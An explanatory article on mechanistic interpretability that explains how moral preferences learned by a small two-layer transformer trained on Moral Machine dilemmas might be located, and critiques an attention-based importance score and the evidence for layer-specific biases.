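# Locating learned biases in small transformers: where moral preferences are computed and how the location is tested

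## What it means to locate a bias inside a transformer

A transformer is a kind of neural network that represents its input as a list of vectors, updates those vectors over a series of layers and computes its answer from one of them. Nearly all current large language models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer learns from examples, and when the examples record human choices it can pick up systematic preferences along with everything else: for the young over the old, say, or for humans over animals. A preference of this sort in a model's decisions, for one kind of person, being or act over another, is a bias. The word carries no verdict. A model that saves five people rather than one has a bias toward larger groups, and most people would want it to. (Engineers also give the name "bias" to a constant term in a network's equations, which has nothing to do with this.)

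Locating a bias means finding the parts of the network that turn a difference between two kinds of people into a difference in the answer. This is work in mechanistic interpretability, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. One reason to locate a bias is to repair it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats localisation as the diagnosis that comes before any change to the model. If one known part produces the preference, an engineer could alter that part and leave the rest alone. This works only if the part causes the preference and does little else, and each condition needs its own test.

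Suppose a model must choose between saving a doctor and saving a criminal, and it assigns an 80 percent probability to saving the doctor. Locating this bias means finding where in the network that preference comes from.

### One input, from tokens to answer

A transformer receives the dilemma as a sequence of units called tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word in a language model, but in a model built for a single task it can stand for, say, one type of character in the scene. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a learned table called the embedding. Language models also need information about word order, which comes either from a position vector added at this point or from an adjustment inside the attention step.

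At the embedding stage the vector for "doctor" holds nothing about the criminal. Any comparison of the two requires information to travel between tokens, and attention heads are the only components that carry it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

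Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the four $W$ matrices are learned, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions the head works in. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1 over all the positions the head can draw on. These are the current and earlier tokens in GPT-style language models, and all the tokens in many classifiers. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula has two separable halves. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head draws from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it transfers. A head can therefore put most of its weight on the criminal's token and still pass on almost nothing from it, if $x_j W_V W_O$ is small.

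After the heads comes the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward network"). It works on each token's vector separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}} = \sum_u n_u\, w_u$$

The function $g$ is nonlinear, and each $n_u$ is the activation of one neuron. A neuron compares the incoming vector with a pattern, its column of $W_{\text{in}}$, and adds its output vector $w_u$ in proportion to its activation. For example, a neuron could activate when the incoming vector encodes a criminal on the left, and its output vector could push the decision to the right.

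Neither kind of component overwrites the vector it works on. Both add to it:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Transformers also rescale the vectors between blocks, but most analyses leave this step out of the equations. The running total at each token is the hidden state, which much of the literature calls the "residual stream". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines "write to the stream" in its glossary as adding a vector to it. What one component adds remains available to every later layer unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

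The answer comes from a single read-out position. A language model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Classifiers often use an extra token, [CLS], placed at the front of the input. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) explains that in BERT, a widely used text model, the final [CLS] vector is the classifier's input, so it has to carry everything the classifier needs from the sequence. In the dilemma, information at the doctor's token can therefore affect the decision only if attention heads have carried it to the read-out position by the last attention step.

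Addition also makes bookkeeping possible. If the score is a linear function of the final hidden state, with weights $r$, then it splits into one term for the starting vector and one for each component:

$$s = r \cdot x^{0} + \sum_k r \cdot c_k$$

where $c_k$ is what component $k$ added at the read-out position. Now run the model twice, once with the doctor on the left and the criminal on the right, once with the two exchanged, and subtract. Any component that adds the same vector in both runs drops out, however large that vector is. The starting vector of a [CLS] token drops out too, because it is identical for every dilemma. The whole preference has to come from what heads and MLP blocks add there.

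Splitting the score into contributions from each component counts only direct contributions. An attention head in an early layer may contribute nothing directly to the score and still affect it strongly, because a later MLP block responds to the head's output. The split is also no longer exact when the read-out is a small nonlinear network, because the contributions then interact before they reach the score.

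### Components, stages and circuits

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can examine or alter separately, such as a head, an MLP block, a neuron or a whole layer. A stage is a point in the order of computation, which starts with the embedding and continues through layer 0, layer 1 and so on. Layers and heads are numbered from zero. Components and stages are easy to confuse. "The bias is in layer 1" can mean that the heads and neurons of layer 1 produce the bias, or that an observer can detect it in the hidden state after layer 1, which also contains a lot of information that layer 1 did not produce.

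Few behaviours plausibly depend on one component alone, so researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that supposedly carries out one behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which the network is a graph with components as nodes and flows of information as edges, and a circuit is a sparse subgraph responsible for the behaviour. An edge can skip layers because all components share the hidden state. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) applied the idea to a point of grammar, how a language model picks the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. A circuit for the doctor and the criminal might consist of a head in layer 0 that copies "criminal, left side" to the read-out position and a few neurons in layer 1 that convert this into a push to the right.

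### Four claims about the same bias

Someone who announces that a model's preference for doctors over criminals "sits in" a certain head could have any of these in mind:

1. The input affects the decision. Replacing the criminal with a doctor changes the model's answer.
2. The information is decodable at a stage. A separate classifier can tell from the hidden state after layer 0 which side the criminal is on.
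3. A component changes the decision when altered. Switching off the head shrinks the preference for the doctor.
4. The component does this for that bias and little else. Switching off the head leaves the preference for children over the elderly about where it was.

Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such evidence using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, which concerns whether A and B occur together. The middle rung is intervention, which concerns whether changing A changes B. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. The ladder doesn't fit the list of claims perfectly, because swapping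 a character is already an intervention, but on the input, which the researcher fully controls and can change without looking inside the model. The ladder applies without adjustment to claims about the model's interior.

To test whether a property of the input affects a model's answer, a researcher builds a minimal pair, two dilemmas that differ only in that property, and compares the two answers. If the criminals in the test set also tend to be in smaller groups, the comparison mixes a bias against criminals with a bias toward larger groups. A clean comparison shows that the bias exists and how large it is, but not where or how the network computes it.

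Testing decodability requires access to the model's hidden states. The researcher records them for many dilemmas, labels each by where the criminal stands, and trains a classifier, or probe, to recover the label. If the probe succeeds on new dilemmas, the information is present in the hidden states, though the model may not use it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's refusals. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both the hidden state and the refusal.

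The additive design of transformers widens the gap between what a probe can read from the hidden state and what the model uses. The criminal's identity is in the embedding from the start, and what enters the hidden state tends to stay, so a probe may succeed at every later stage just by reading what remains from the embedding. The information may also lie along a direction that no later component responds to, in which case the decision would be the same without it. A flexible enough probe can also compute a quantity itself when the hidden state held only the inputs needed to compute it.

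To show that a feature or component is decision-relevant, a researcher has to intervene inside the network by rerunning the dilemma with part of the computation forced to a different value. That value may be zero or an average (ablation), or the component's output on another input (activation patching). In Pearl's notation, the researcher compares $p(y)$, the original distribution of answers, with $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, the distribution when the hidden value $h$ is set to $\tilde h$. A difference shows that intervening at this point changes the answer under the conditions tested.

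A positive result does not single out the mechanism, because other components may be able to produce the same preference. A negative result can also be misleading. If two heads both carry the criminal's identity to the read-out position, removing either one may change nothing. Removing any part of a network also reduces its capacity somewhat, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from removing a random set of components of the same size and type. Averages can also hide a head's effect if it strengthens the preference in half the dilemmas and weakens it equally in the other half.

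Specificity is the most demanding of the four because it concerns behaviours other than the one under study. Li and Subramani observe that a component can be critical for one task simply because it is critical for every task. The invented figures below show how this could mislead someone looking for the source of the doctor–criminal preference. Each number is the gap in probability between the two options.

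| | Doctor over criminal | Child over elderly person | Larger group over smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Head A removed | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Head B removed | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Head B is the better candidate, although a researcher who measured only the first column would choose head A, which has the larger effect on the target preference. Removing head A eliminates roughly three quarters of every preference, as one would expect of a head that carries all information about one side of the dilemma to the read-out position. Subtracting the average drop in the other two preferences from the drop in the target preference gives −0.02 for head A and 0.17 for head B. Li and Subramani instead keep the task fixed and vary which circuit they remove. Their specificity gap is the drop in accuracy when they remove the task's own circuit, minus the average drop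 when they remove the circuits of other tasks. Both measures depend on which behaviours the researcher includes, so head B might matter just as much for a preference that nobody tested.

### Why researchers use small models, and how small they are

Claims about specificity require testing every component against every behaviour, and ideally combinations of components too, because one component can back up another, as the two redundant heads do. A transformer with two layers and two heads per layer has four heads and two MLP blocks. There are 64 ways to switch those six components on or off, and a researcher can try them all. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, according to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The heads alone allow about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations. The open models of two to four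 billion parameters that Li and Subramani use have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

Small purpose-built models also take little compute to retrain, so a researcher can repeat the training from different random starting weights and check whether the same head ends up with the same role, or remove all criminals from the training data and see what changes. Researchers studying a released language model often have just one trained copy. A purpose-built model can also have simple inputs. If dilemmas draw on 23 types of character, there are 253 pairs to compare, few enough to test them all. For similar reasons, Elhage and colleagues began with models that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers.

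"Small" transformers vary widely in size, which is usually measured in parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. The smallest are made for one task. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026), for example, describes a two-layer network of 104,000 parameters trained on human answers to trolley-style dilemmas. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card, or about 1,200 times as many. The smallest current open language models have from a few hundred million to around one billion. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a family of five models from the research institute Ai2, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, meant for research on modest hardware. Such families use one training recipe at several sizes, so researchers can compare sizes without changing everything else.

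Models near a billion parameters can differ from the textbook design in more than size. A 0.8-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's model group, has 24 layers and a hidden state of 1,024 numbers per token. Only six of those layers use the kind of attention described above. The other 18 use a linear variant that keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, so they have no table of softmax attention weights for a researcher to inspect.

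## A two-layer model trained on Moral Machine dilemmas

Goel and colleagues trained their 104,000-parameter network on answers from the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one of two groups, depending on whether it stays on course or swerves, and the player clicks on the outcome they prefer. The game went online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

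### The game and its data

Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 cover six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: male versus female, young versus old, fit versus less fit, high versus low status, humans versus pets, and more lives versus fewer. The platform also randomised which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Criminals, pregnant women and doctors belong to none of these nine factors, and Awad and colleagues say these characters mostly served to make the scenarios less repetitive. The experiment therefore did not set out to study the pregnant woman and the criminal, the two characters with the most extreme effects in the two-layer model.

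The strongest human preferences were for humans over animals, for more lives over fewer, and for the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. These preferences varied in strength by region. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a broadly eastern cluster of countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a southern cluster. The players selected themselves, and the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125 among the 130 countries with at least 100. A model given the dilemma but no information about the player can learn only a blend of these preferences, weighted towards the countries with the most players.

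Goel and colleagues kept only the decisions of players who had filled in the game's optional survey, which left 5.4 million decisions, roughly one in seven. They set aside 1.7 million unique scenarios for validation and trained on the rest. "Unique" presumably means that the scenario occurs only once in the data, because the stated purpose was to keep validation scenarios out of the training set.

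### How a dilemma enters the network

The network receives each dilemma as 46 tokens, 23 per outcome, with the [CLS] token in front. Every type has a token on each side whether or not it occurs there, so a dilemma with one doctor and one criminal still fills all 46 places, most of them with a count of zero. The starting vector of a token joins three learned pieces end to end:

$$x^{0} = [\,\text{type}(c)\,;\ \text{count}(n)\,;\ \text{side}(t)\,]$$

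The first piece has 32 numbers and encodes the type $c$. The second has 16 and encodes $n$, how many of that type are present. The third also has 16 and encodes the side $t$, which is 0 or 1. Together they give a width of 64, which the hidden state keeps throughout. The design reflects the hypothesis that moral decisions depend on who is affected, how many, and on which side.

The model has no position embeddings. Attention alone ignores token order, so without the side piece the model could not distinguish a criminal in outcome 0 from a criminal in outcome 1.

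Goel and colleagues call all 23 types characters, although the original game had 20. Elsewhere they call two of the tokens, CrossingSignal and Intervention, context tokens. Both names match columns in the Moral Machine files. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* describes a format with one row per outcome and adjacent columns for Intervention, PedPed, Barrier and CrossingSignal. Twenty characters and three such columns would make 23, but Goel and colleagues do not list the 23 types.

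Two layers follow, each with two attention heads and an MLP block of 256 neurons. According to the workshop version by Goel and colleagues, the network rescales the vectors before each block rather than after it. A small classifier then reduces the final hidden state of the [CLS] token from 64 numbers to 32, and then to a single score $f$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, turns the score into a probability that outcome 1 is preferred. Because the classifier is nonlinear, the exact split of a score into one term per component does not apply to this model.

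The design also limits what the first attention step can do. The [CLS] token starts from the same vector in every dilemma, so its query in layer 0 is always the same, and the match between that query and another token depends only on the other token's type, count and side. Leaving the rescaling aside, the match is a sum of three terms, which the exponential in the softmax turns into a product:

$$a_{\text{CLS},(c,n,t)} \propto e^{\alpha_c}\, e^{\beta_n}\, e^{\gamma_t}$$

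A head with a large $\alpha$ for criminals and a larger $\beta$ for a count of one than for zero will put most of its weight on a criminal who is present. If $W_V$ picks out the side piece, the [CLS] token receives something like "criminal on side 0". But the [CLS] token's weight on the criminal cannot depend on whether a child or a cat stands opposite, except through the requirement that all weights add up to 1. The model has to combine information about the two characters later, in the MLP block of layer 0, in layer 1 or in the final classifier.

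### Where the parameters are

The stated sizes are enough to reconstruct the parameter count. In the standard layout, where every matrix comes with a vector of constant terms, one layer has:

| Part of one layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention ($W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O$) | 4 × (64 × 64 + 64) | 16,640 |
| MLP block | (64 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 64 + 64) | 33,088 |
| Two rescaling steps | 2 × (64 + 64) | 256 |
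| Total | | 49,984 |

The two layers have 99,968 parameters. The final classifier adds 2,113, and the embedding tables and the [CLS] vector add about 1,000 more. The total is about 103,000, close to the reported 104,000. The difference may come from details the paper doesn't specify, such as the number of rows in the count table.

Goel and colleagues map biases layer by layer using the attention weights, and they examine the MLP neurons in a separate experiment. The matrices that determine the attention weights, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, hold only a sixth of each layer's parameters, while the MLP block holds two thirds.

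### Averaging over both orders

Whether a dilemma lists the doctor first or the criminal first should make no difference to who is saved. Nothing in the architecture guarantees this, because the network learns separate vectors for side 0 and side 1 and can treat them differently. Goel and colleagues observed that the trained model was in fact not symmetric. They therefore run each dilemma in both orders and average:

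$$p(\mathcal{O}_1 \succ \mathcal{O}_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(f(\mathcal{O}_0,\mathcal{O}_1)) + (1 - \sigma(f(\mathcal{O}_1,\mathcal{O}_0)))\big]$$

Suppose the model gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.80 in the original order. When the outcomes are swapped, outcome 0 is in second place and the model gives it 0.30, which leaves 0.70 for outcome 1. The average for outcome 1 is 0.75. Swapping the outcomes in the formula always gives one minus the original value, so the answers for the two orders can no longer contradict each other.

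Averaging over the two orders corrects the output but doesn't change the network. If an attention head pushes every decision toward side 0 regardless of who stands there, the push still affects each run, even though it largely cancels out in the average. A researcher who switched that head off and looked at only one order would see decisions change, and could wrongly conclude that the head was the source of a preference between characters.

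### How accurate the model is

Goel and colleagues tried four configurations and report the share of validation decisions that each predicted correctly.

| Configuration | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Width 32, two layers of two heads | 76.5% |
| Width 64, two layers of two heads | 77.1% |
| Width 64, two layers of four heads | 77.3% |
| Width 64, three layers of four heads | 77.5% |

They chose the second model because the largest gained only 0.4 points and would have been harder to analyse. They rejected the narrowest because it would have had only 16 numbers to encode 23 types. All the results in the table fall within one percentage point of each other. Adding a third layer made the network nearly 50% larger and gained 0.2 points.

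The 77 percent accuracy would be less impressive if players' choices fell mostly on one of the two listed sides, because a model could then score well by always naming that side. The paper does not report this share for human choices, but it does say that 77.7 percent of the labels computed from the model's own character weights fall on one side. The averaging formula removes this shortcut, because a model that gives the same answer in both orders ends up at exactly 0.5. This works if the accuracies in the table come from averaged predictions, as Goel and colleagues imply when they say that they apply the formula at inference.

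A better yardstick comes from psychology. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted a series of models to 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Their hand-built models give each side a value and convert the two values into a probability:

$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_i u_i\, l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m, \qquad P(\text{save left}) = \frac{e^{v_{\text{left}}}}{e^{v_{\text{left}}} + e^{v_{\text{right}}}}$$

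Here $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ on that side, $u_i$ is the weight of one such character, and $f_m$ marks whether a principle, such as a penalty for crossing illegally, applies. A character has the same weight on either side, so these models have the symmetry that the transformer lacks. For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues trained a plain neural network with 42 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units.

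| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two principles only: penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| One weight for each of the 20 characters | 71.9% |
| Both together (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| The same, plus the game's six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| The same, plus further contrasts and their interactions | 76.8% |
| Plain neural network | 76.8% |
| Table lookup | 80.4% |

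The last row estimates the ceiling on accuracy. A table lookup predicts the majority choice for each dilemma, so it is wrong only for players who chose differently. No model that receives only the dilemma can do better on those data. The true ceiling for new decisions is lower than 80.4 percent, because Agrawal and colleagues tested the lookup on the same answers they used to build the table. For example, the lookup is always right for a dilemma with only one recorded answer.

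Compared with these figures, 77.1 percent looks about as high as anyone gets with this kind of data, but it does not show that the transformer beats the plain network. Agrawal and colleagues used only dilemmas between pedestrians and did not restrict the sample to players who took the survey. Both teams tested on dilemmas absent from training, but Agrawal and colleagues matched the training and test dilemmas for how many answers each had received. If Goel and colleagues validated on scenarios that occur only once, their validation set differs systematically from the training data. The dilemmas that recur most involve small groups. For example, one version of girl against old woman, with the girl crossing illegally in the car's path, drew 11,554 answers. The validation set would therefore lean toward large and unusual groups. A table lookup on it would score 100 percent because each scenario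 has only one answer, so that score could not be used to estimate a ceiling.

Such choices easily change the result by more than the 0.3 points in question. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a preliminary version of the work, reported 77.4 percent for a network of the same design on 12.5 million decisions.

### What the accuracy says about the mechanism

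The model's high accuracy suggests that it has preferences worth locating. It has learned most of what is predictable in the players' choices, so its biases probably reflect theirs rather than poor training.

Accuracy is weak evidence of how the network computes those preferences, because very different computations achieve almost the same accuracy. A simple regression with 22 weights covers about 84 percent of the gap between chance and the lookup ceiling, and the plain network, with roughly 3,500 parameters, covers 88 percent. The best hand-built model matches the plain network using explicit rules, including one for dilemmas that pit humans against animals, a distinction the network never received as an input. Goel and colleagues conclude that moral competence does not require large pretrained models. The regression result suggests a more modest conclusion, that majority choices in this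 game can mostly be predicted by adding up weights.

A small gap in accuracy can also hide a reversed preference. In the preliminary study, the regression with character weights and both principles was 76.3 percent accurate, only 1.1 points below the network. But when a pregnant woman was crossing illegally in the car's path and a cat was crossing legally on the other side, players saved the woman 77.9 percent of the time, while the network predicted 79.7 percent and the regression 41.1 percent. The regression's penalties for swerving and illegal crossing had together outweighed the difference between its weights for the woman and the cat. Anyone who used the regression as a stand-in for human preferences would have drawn the wrong conclusion about species in these cases.

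### Which characters change the decision

Goel and colleagues generated 20,000 synthetic scenarios to find out which characters the model favours. They used DoWhy, a software library for causal inference, to estimate each character's average treatment effect, which is the average change in the model's probability of preferring outcome 1 when that character is present in outcome 1.

Groups that contain a criminal also tend to be larger, so the estimate comes from a linear regression that includes the total number of individuals on each side:

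$$p = \beta_0 + \tau_c T_c + \beta_1\, \text{total}_0 + \beta_2\, \text{total}_1$$

The coefficient $\tau_c$ is the effect of character $c$. Because the totals are fixed, adding a criminal means removing some other character, so each effect is relative to the average of the other characters. This helps explain why the effects for men and women are near zero, which Goel and colleagues take as a sign that these characters serve as moral baselines.

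The next table lists the effects beside the character weights from Agrawal and colleagues' final hand-built model. The first column of numbers gives changes in probability, and the second gives changes in log-odds for each additional character.

| Character | Effect in the two-layer model | Weight in the hand-built model |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +0.12 | 0.502 |
| Baby in a stroller | +0.11 | 0.537 |
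| Girl | +0.09 | 0.466 |
| Boy | +0.08 | 0.452 |
| Man, woman | −0.01 to −0.02 | 0.339, 0.360 |
| Homeless person | −0.04 | 0.208 |
| Cat | −0.05 | 0.285 |
| Old woman | −0.06 | 0.264 |
| Criminal | −0.10 | −0.093 |

The ranking is nearly the same in both columns, with the same four characters at the top and the criminal at the bottom. The pregnant woman and the criminal are 22 percentage points apart, so a character's identity affects the model's output considerably even when group sizes are equal.

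The old woman ranks below the cat in both columns, whereas Awad and colleagues found that the cat was spared least when each character appeared alone. The hand-built model may explain this difference, because most of its preference for humans comes from a separate term, worth 1.034, that applies only when a group of humans faces a group of animals. This situation is rare in randomly mixed groups, and a cat among several people only slightly reduces its side's chance of being spared. If the transformer learned something similar, its average effect for cats would be mild even though it strongly favours a human over a cat in a direct choice between the two. The size of a treatment effect, and sometimes its rank, therefore depends on how the researchers sampled the scenarios, which the paper does not describe.

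Goel and colleagues could also have used minimal pairs instead of a regression. Replacing the criminal with a man and rerunning the model gives the exact effect of that change in that scenario. Averaging these effects over many scenarios does not require assuming that they are linear.

Neither method shows where the model computes a preference, because both change only the input. Running the same 20,000 scenarios through the hand-built model would produce the same kind of table, even though that model has no layers, heads or neurons in which to locate a preference.

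### Two meanings of legality

Goel and colleagues study five biases, including "legality", their term for the preference for law-abiding characters over the Criminal character. In the original experiment, the factor called "law" was whether pedestrians were crossing on a legal signal, which any character, including a criminal, could do. The two-layer model receives these two kinds of information through different tokens. A finding about its legality bias therefore concerns the Criminal token, and the model could process jaywalking in other parts of the network. Agrawal and colleagues also needed separate terms for the two, with a weight of 1.115 for the crossing signal and −0.093 for each criminal.

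Players' treatment of criminals also depended on species. In Moral Machine dilemmas between one human and one dog, players saved an adult man 66 to 85 percent of the time and a criminal 37 to 56 percent of the time, depending on the signal and the car's path. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison in a preregistered experiment with new participants, who spared humans more often overall but still spared the criminal less often (63 to 78 percent) than the man (81 to 91 percent). The researchers' model fitted the data better with a separate rule for criminals against animals, which removed most of the advantage humans otherwise have. A network that reproduces these choices has to combine the criminal's status and the presence of an animal somewhere, even if its legality bias and species bias belong to different layers, as Goel and colleagues report.

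## Attention weights as a map of where biases sit

Goel and colleagues examined the attention weights of their network's four heads, two in each layer, because treatment effects do not show which layer produces a preference.

### The importance score

Goel and colleagues looked at five biases: legality (criminals against law-abiding characters), gender (men against women), social role (executives and doctors against homeless people), age (children against the elderly) and species (humans against animals). For each bias they generated contrasting scenarios. They then related the attention weights $\alpha_{\ell,h}$ of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to a bias score $b$, the model's preference for the favoured group:

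$$I_{\ell,h} = \text{Var}(\alpha_{\ell,h}) \cdot |\text{Corr}(\alpha_{\ell,h},\, b)|$$

The variance measures how much the head's attention changes, and the correlation measures how closely those changes follow the preference. The absolute value discards the correlation's direction, so a head can score equally high whether its attention rises or falls as the bias grows. A layer's total is the sum of its heads' scores.

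Because variance is squared, a head whose attention varies three times as widely as another's gets nine times the score at the same correlation. A head with a variance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.2 scores 0.01, and so does a head with a variance of 0.01 and a perfect correlation. The size of the bias doesn't affect the score. If every value of $b$ moved a hundred times closer to the average, the correlation would stay the same. A head could therefore score well on gender even though the model hardly distinguishes men from women.

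The formula also doesn't specify how to turn a head's attention weights into the one number per scenario that a correlation with $b$ needs. In every scenario, a head has a table of weights, one for each pair of the 47 tokens. Averaging the table won't work, because each row adds up to 1 and the average is always 1/47. Goel and colleagues presumably picked particular tokens or treated the entries separately, but they do not say which.

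### Legality in layer 0, species in layer 1

Legality scored 0.013 in layer 0, with 0.011 of that from head 1, and almost nothing in layer 1. Species showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.013 in layer 1, with 0.012 of that from head 1. Age and social role were spread over both layers but concentrated in different heads. Goel and colleagues do not discuss where the gender bias is located.

They interpret the pattern as a division of labour in which early layers detect conspicuous attributes of individuals and later layers compare the two outcomes. On this account, the model identifies criminals early, from the embeddings, and carries that judgment forward. It distinguishes humans from animals later because doing so requires reasoning over several characters.

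Part of this follows from the architecture, because the [CLS] token's attention in layer 0 cannot depend on who stands opposite whom. If the scores come from that attention, a high score in layer 0 must reflect individual tokens in any network with this design.

The claim about species is more informative but less certain. A cat's identity is in its embedding, just as a criminal's is, so species need not be processed in a later layer. The hand-built model of Agrawal and colleagues provides some outside evidence for the interpretation, because most of its preference for humans depends on comparing the two groups, whereas each criminal lowers only the value of its own side. But the importance score does not measure comparison. To test for it, a researcher could keep a cat on one side, replace the dog opposite with a child, and see whether the attention in layer 1 changes.

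### Two heads that the score misjudges

Suppose a man on side 1 faces a criminal on side 0 in half of the test dilemmas and another man in the other half. The model spares the man on side 1 with probability 0.80 when he faces the criminal and 0.50 when he faces another man. Suppose also that two heads carry information to the [CLS] token.

One head has constant attention. It always puts 0.30 of its weight on the Criminal token of side 0 and the rest on [CLS] itself. This is possible because the Criminal token is part of the input even when its count is zero. The head copies the count, so it transfers 0.30 × 1 when there is a criminal and 0.30 × 0 when there isn't, and later components turn that difference into the whole preference. Its attention never changes, so the variance is 0 and so is the score. (Strictly speaking, the correlation of a constant is undefined.)

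The other head's weight on the Criminal token is 0.40 when a criminal is present and 0.10 when not. Each value is 0.15 from the average of 0.25, so the variance is 0.0225. The weight's correlation with the preference is 1, so the score is also 0.0225, higher than any layer total for legality or species in the study. But the head's output changes the hidden state along a direction that no later component responds to.

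| | Criminal present | No criminal | Importance score | Preference gap if the head is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of sparing the man on side 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | | |
| Attention of the constant head | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention of the tracking head | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.0225 | 0.30 |

The tracking head scores high because the criminal's presence drives both the head's attention and the model's preference, although neither influences the other.

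Layer 0 of the actual model could contain a constant head. If the part of the embedding that encodes the count does not affect the match between [CLS] and the other tokens, the attention weights are the same in every dilemma, but the matrix $W_V$ can still pick out the count. Training is less likely to produce a head as useless as the tracking one. Most real heads probably fall between the two, and we can't tell where from the importance score.

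*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaces the attention matrices of pretrained language models with constant ones. If a model relies heavily on attention, this should make it perform much worse. Doing the same to one head at a time in the two-layer model would show how much of the legality bias depends on each head's attention varying with the input.

The score also leaves out the MLP blocks, which have no attention weights but hold most of each layer's parameters. "Legality sits in layer 0" therefore describes the attention patterns of four heads, and the finding would be the same even if the MLP block of layer 1 computed most of the legality bias.

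### How often chance would separate the biases

The main claim of Goel and colleagues is that different biases sit at different stages of the computation. With only two layers, some separation is likely even if the location of each bias means nothing. Suppose each bias has its highest total in layer 0 or layer 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Two biases named in advance then end up in different layers half the time. For all five, the probability that they do not all share one layer is

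$$1 - 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{15}{16}$$

If legality and species stand out because they differed most, the relevant figure is closer to 15/16 than to 1/2. But assuming independence is a simplification, because a head whose attention varies a lot in all scenarios would raise its layer's score for every bias. That would make the biases less likely to land in different layers by chance.

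A defender of the result can reply that it shows more than where each bias peaks. Legality is almost absent from layer 1, and a near-total concentration is much rarer than a bare majority. How much rarer depends on the distribution expected by chance. If the share of a bias in layer 0 were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, two biases named in advance would each have at least 90 percent of their score in one layer, and in opposite layers, only 2 percent of the time. With five biases to choose from, at least one such pair would turn up about 15 percent of the time. Squaring makes lopsided splits more common than this assumption implies, since a threefold difference in how widely attention swings is enough for a 90–10 split.

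A permutation test would replace the invented assumption with data. The researcher shuffles the bias scores among the scenarios, so that any remaining correlation with attention is accidental, then recomputes the importance scores, and repeats this about a thousand times. Shuffling doesn't change the variance of the attention weights. If the importance scores for legality are still concentrated in layer 0 after shuffling, the concentration comes from how much the layer-0 heads vary, not from any connection with the preference. Goel and colleagues report no such comparison.

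They also don't report repeat training runs, which would show whether the same split appears from other random starting weights. Those runs could be compared by layer but not by head number, because the two heads of a layer are interchangeable before training and "head 1" in one run could be "head 0" in the next.

### Relevance scores for single tokens

Goel and colleagues also used a method that explains one decision at a time. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, designed it because they considered it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention weights. Their method begins with each layer's attention table $A$ and computes the gradient $\nabla A$, which measures how much the output for the chosen answer would change if each weight rose slightly. It multiplies every gradient by a relevance value $R$, obtained by tracing the answer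 back through all the layers, MLP blocks included. It then drops negative products and averages over the heads:

$$G_\ell = \text{mean}_h\,(\nabla A_\ell \odot R_\ell)^+$$

For a network with two layers, the relevance table is

$$C = (I + G_1)(I + G_0) = I + G_1 + G_0 + G_1 G_0$$

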